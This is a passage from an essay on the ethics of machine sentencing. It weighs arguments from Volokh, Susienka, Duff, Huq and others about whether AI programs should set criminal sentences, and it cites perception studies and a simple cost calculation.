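Volokh's test has a bigger problem with sentencing because it measures quality by persuasion. An expert may well be able to tell whether an opinion applies a rule convincingly, but an opinion that defends a 48-month sentence for robbery would probably be just as convincing if it defended 54 months. A panel that reads opinions one at a time also wouldn't notice if unemployed defendants were getting an extra year. Volokh would look for such bias by rerunning cases with one personal detail changed, but this can't show how much time the use of a knife should add to a sentence.

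A contest based on written files may also leave out part of what judges do. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the decision itself. In Volokh's contest, the judges would work from the same file as the program, so they would miss anything they might have learned from hearing the defendant.

### Accepting a moral verdict on trust

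People readily trust a mechanic about an engine noise, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a trustworthy friend says so. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who does this may know that it is wrong but lacks moral understanding, meaning they can't explain why it is wrong or work out what follows for a different case, such as eating oysters. Hills thinks we need this understanding to justify ourselves to others and to act for the right reasons. McGrath treats the oddness as a puzzle for moral realists, because if moral truths exist independently of us, asking an expert about them should be no stranger than asking the mechanic.

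A judge who writes "grade II harm" because a program printed it is in the same position as the person who follows the friend. She can't explain to the defence lawyer why losing all one's savings is grade II, or judge whether losing half of them would be too.

But judges already defer often. A judge uses a five-year starting point from the English robbery guideline without having to work out why five years is right, and she follows a binding precedent even if she thinks it is mistaken. If moral deference were always unacceptable, much ordinary sentencing would be too.

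This reply only partly succeeds. A judge who uses the guideline still has to decide how serious the harm was, and a precedent contains reasons that she can extend to a new case or find inapplicable. A program that grades this fraud leaves her nothing to decide. But if it also shows her reasons that she can follow and finds convincing, she has learned from it as she might from a colleague, and the objection mostly no longer applies.

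The offender may not care much about the judge's understanding. A patient would rather get the right diagnosis from a doctor who trusts a scan than the wrong one from a doctor who thought it through. Losing that understanding matters more for the court system as a whole, because if a generation of judges copied their ratings of seriousness from a program, few people would be left to notice when it started making mistakes.

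### Does a judge owe the defendant a human decision?

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that judges owe defendants a human decision even if a machine would always reach the same result as human experts. She relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve just because they are moral agents. To show a defendant this respect, someone has to appreciate what the sentence will mean for the defendant's life, endorse it and take responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge doesn't do this if she reads out a four-year sentence chosen by a program without making the decision her own.

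Susienka thinks giving everyone the same machine wouldn't help, because it would treat defendants equally without anybody recognising them. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, similarly worries that AI lacks a judge's ability to empathise with people's failings and follies, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026).

Susienka also objects that a machine judges people like the defendant, not the defendant himself, because probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This goes too far. If 95% of patients with an illness recover, a patient who has it can infer something about her own prospects. Volokh adds that judges rely on generalisations too, for example when they distrust a witness because he is a close friend of one of the parties.

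A human judge may not recognize an offender as an individual either. A judge who spends three minutes on a shoplifter and gives the usual sentence has hardly done so. If a judge gives a robber five years when the program would correctly have given him four, the robber could reasonably say that the judge's sentence showed him less respect than the program's would have.

Perhaps a judge could hear the defendant, explain the sentence and answer his questions, while the machine sets the length of the sentence. Susienka would say that the judge would still only be reporting the machine's output. She also doubts that a power to override would change this, because judges would be under pressure to conform. So the judge would have to be willing to reject the machine's sentence, and whenever the judge rejects a correct one, the defendant or his victim suffers for it.

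Susienka doesn't think a human must always decide. She accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option, and that people whom courts have treated unfairly may prefer one. She would let public debate determine which decisions need a human.

### Can a machine blame anyone?

Von Hirsch's view that punishment expresses blame raises the question of who is blaming the offender. The philosopher Antony Duff treats punishment as communication, in which the community tells the offender that he has done wrong and tries to persuade him to accept this, repent and make amends. He has to be able to answer, because the community is addressing him as one of its members. A program can print that a robbery was grave, but it may not be able to blame the robber, because it doesn't belong to the community he wronged.

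Defenders of machine sentencing can reply that a judge blames the offender on the state's behalf, not her own, and that the state can also express blame through a rule. In England and Wales, everyone convicted of murder gets a life sentence. The judge chooses the minimum term but must impose the life sentence, and few people would say that sentence expresses no blame.

However, Parliament chose that penalty because it considers murder the most serious crime. By contrast, if a program gives one robber 48 months and another 51, using weights that no official has examined, the state has punished the second man more, but nobody has judged him more to blame. The extra three months are then closer to a tax than to a fine, in von Hirsch's sense. The state can express its judgment through a program if a legislature has approved the program's weights, but it is much harder to see what the state means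 by a number from a language model.

Duff's theory also requires someone to listen to the offender. A judge can do this even when a program proposes the sentence, as long as the offender's answer can change the sentence.

### The value of doubt

In the 2026 film *Mercy*, an AI judge gives a policeman 90 minutes to lower his guilt score from 97.5% to 92%, or it will execute him for murdering his wife. Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, argued that year that this misrepresents judgement. Software measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors have to consider what kind of uncertainty they feel, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak. Because they fear hurting an innocent person, they remember that they are responsible for the verdict.

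Chakravarti writes about guilt, but sentencing judges have doubts too. A judge who hesitates between four and five years for a robbery may reread the file, or give four to be safe.

Some of the history she cites supports the opposite view. The legal historian James Whitman traces the idea of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who were afraid to judge and punish because they thought this belonged to God. He suggests that requiring all twelve jurors to agree gave them moral comfort by spreading the responsibility among them. Susienka, by contrast, thinks that courts fail to show respect when responsibility is spread so widely that nobody feels it.

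Doubt may well make jurors and judges more careful, and so more accurate, but comparing their decisions with the machine's would already take any such gain into account. If the machine still judged better, doubt would be a reason to let a human decide only if it were valuable for its own sake. It may be, since most of us would be uneasy about a judge who could send someone to prison for ten years without any qualms. But it is hard to justify making a prisoner serve extra time just so that the person sentencing him feels doubt.

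Volokh is more willing to keep human jurors than human judges. He accepts that people may want criminal defendants to have the option of a human jury as a safety valve.

### Who may set the weights, and who may change them?

Whoever decides how much a knife adds to a criminal's sentence has power over every criminal who uses one. Citizens can vote out legislators who set these penalties badly, and they can argue with judges and appeal against their decisions, but they can't vote out a program.

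Citizens can vote out the people who choose the program. In many countries they don't elect judges, and the weights judges use are mostly unwritten. If a legislature debated a program's weights and published them, citizens might have more control over sentencing than they do now. Volokh expects that politicians would choose between AI judges with different legal philosophies, much as they now choose Supreme Court justices. Democratic authority therefore gives humans a strong claim to set the weights, but a weaker claim to decide every case.

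Susienka answers that when people have to apply a law to particular defendants, they keep asking whether the law is right. Judges see every week what a law does to a defendant and his family, which legislators seldom see. After sentencing crack dealers one at a time, many American judges came to think the 100-to-1 crack-to-powder sentencing ratio was unjust. Juries have sometimes refused to convict people under laws they thought wrong. A program would apply the same laws without flagging any injustice its designers had not foreseen.

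She also thinks handing over such decisions harms the people who hand them over. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she argues that democracy depends on citizens feeling responsible for their society, and that they lose this feeling when they believe their judgement isn't needed. This is plausible but hard to test, and most citizens never sentence anyone even now.

Moral views also change. Legislators can update a program, but one that learns from human judgements needs new judgements to learn from. If courts handed over all sentencing today, then in twenty years the program would have only human sentences at least twenty years old to learn from. Courts could avoid this by having judges decide a random sample of cases without the program, perhaps one in twenty. They could then also see whether judges' sentences were moving away from the program's.

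If there are independent moral truths, this drift could mean that the judges are getting worse. The argument from authority is that people who disagree about right and wrong need a way to settle the matter that they can all take part in, and that they can reverse when they change their minds. This is true even if the public is sometimes wrong. It is a good reason to keep the weights under human control, but people can be punished unjustly before the public changes its mind, as those imprisoned for helping slaves escape were.

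### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Some people want the law to give everyone a right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible justifications: that humans are more accurate overall, that people need to take part in decisions about them and offer reasons, that machines don't give individual cases reasoned consideration, and that machine decisions harm society more widely. He finds that none justifies a general right.

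Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where the city used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. The tool was very effective, but the city abandoned it in 2018 under community pressure, and human decision-makers had a far lower success rate. A right to a human decision would have protected the worse method. Huq instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which takes account of fair procedure, privacy and equality.

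A right to appeal to a human could also favour the rich. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who persuade human reviewers to raise marks that were rightly low. Similarly, if only defendants with good lawyers appealed against a program's sentences, courts might shorten sentences for rich robbers but not for poor ones.

People who favour machine sentencing can't simply rely on Huq, however, because he would not use machines for decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", or where there is nothing suitable to predict. These limits may allow a program that predicts whether someone will miss court, but they exclude one that weighs the seriousness of a robbery. That is a moral judgment, and there is probably nothing suitable to predict either, unless the program merely predicts what judges would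 say.

Huq's argument is strongest for factual questions. He also thinks the real dispute is often about when humans take part, since people design the machines, choose their data and decide what they should predict. On this view, a legislature that debates how much a knife should add to a sentence for robbery has already put human judgement into every such sentence.

### What people think of punishment by machine

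Lord Sumption predicts that people will be less willing to accept a decision against them if it seems to come from a machine. The evidence is mixed. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked 209 people to read about a punishment that either a judge or an AI program had chosen. In one case, a dog owner who refused to pick up the dog's waste got two hours of community service. In another, someone who set fire to dry grass and destroyed ten hectares of forest got a year in prison. Each participant read one version of one case and rated the punishment from 1 to 7.

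| | Judge | AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Dog waste: how much the punishment discourages others | 3.84 | 5.07 |
| Dog waste: how fair it is | 5.57 | 5.61 |
| Fire: how much the punishment discourages others | 4.37 | 3.94 |
| Fire: how fair it is | 4.85 | 4.49 |

People thought the AI program's punishment would deter dog owners more than the judge's, and they considered the two equally fair. For the fire, the difference in deterrence was not statistically significant. Grolleau and colleagues suggest that AI punishments could deter less if people thought a machine couldn't convey moral condemnation, but their results neither confirm this nor rule it out. The participants, none of whom was facing the punishment, were friends, relatives and fellow students of the students who recruited them, with only 44 to 65 in each group.

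In two larger experiments published in 2022 by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, people thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and people could understand its decision. This suggests that people want a human judge partly for the chance to speak and to get an explanation.

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) discusses the tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. This preference is probably a mistake in weather forecasting, but it is harder to call it a mistake in sentencing, because someone may reasonably want more from a judge than accuracy.

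These attitudes may not last. Volokh notes that Americans disapproved of in vitro fertilisation by 62% to 26% in a 1969 poll, but by 1978 they approved of it by 60% to 28%. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also says that public preferences for human decisions may weaken. But Volokh accepts that as long as the public thinks machine judges are illegitimate, this may be reason enough not to use them, even if the public is being irrational.

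### The price of a human decision

The people who would pay for keeping a worse human judge are mostly the ones she sentences. Imagine that courts sentence 2,000 robbers a year, that judges give 600 of them a year too long and that a program would do this to only 200. Keeping the judges then costs 400 people a year of undeserved prison each, every year. A robber who doesn't yet know his sentence has a 30% chance of an undeserved year with a judge and 10% with the program. The difference is worth

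(0.30 − 0.10) × 1 year = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks

Some robbers might accept an average of ten more weeks in prison to have their sentence decided by a person who understands what prison will do to them. Most probably would not, and it seems strange to impose those weeks on them for the sake of their dignity. Victims also suffer when judges are too lenient. Leaving the decision to judges may also hurt some groups more than others, since judges in Virginia were more likely to be lenient to white defendants than to black defendants with the same high risk scores.

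Nobody can currently do this calculation for real sentences, because it requires knowing which ones are a year too long. Ryberg's problem therefore weakens the case for replacing judges, but it doesn't show that keeping them is harmless. If a program is much better at noticing that the robber held a phone, not a knife, ignoring it is clearly harmful on any theory.

Courts might let defendants choose between the program and a judge, which Susienka's concession seems to allow, but the timing of the choice would matter. Suppose the program gives a robber four years and his judge is equally likely to give three or five. If he has to choose in advance, he can expect four years from either. If he can see both sentences first, he will take the shorter one, and the average falls to three and a half years although the robbery is no less serious. Letting defendants choose also wouldn't address Susienka's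 concern about citizens who stop taking responsibility, since a defendant can't waive that responsibility on everyone's behalf.

Another possibility is to let the judge shorten the program's sentence but never lengthen it. She would still have to hear the defendant and decide whether to endorse the sentence, and no one would serve extra time because of her mistakes. She could still be too lenient, and judges might again favor some groups over others. A court could watch for this by comparing how often she shortens sentences for defendants who differ only in ways that shouldn't matter.
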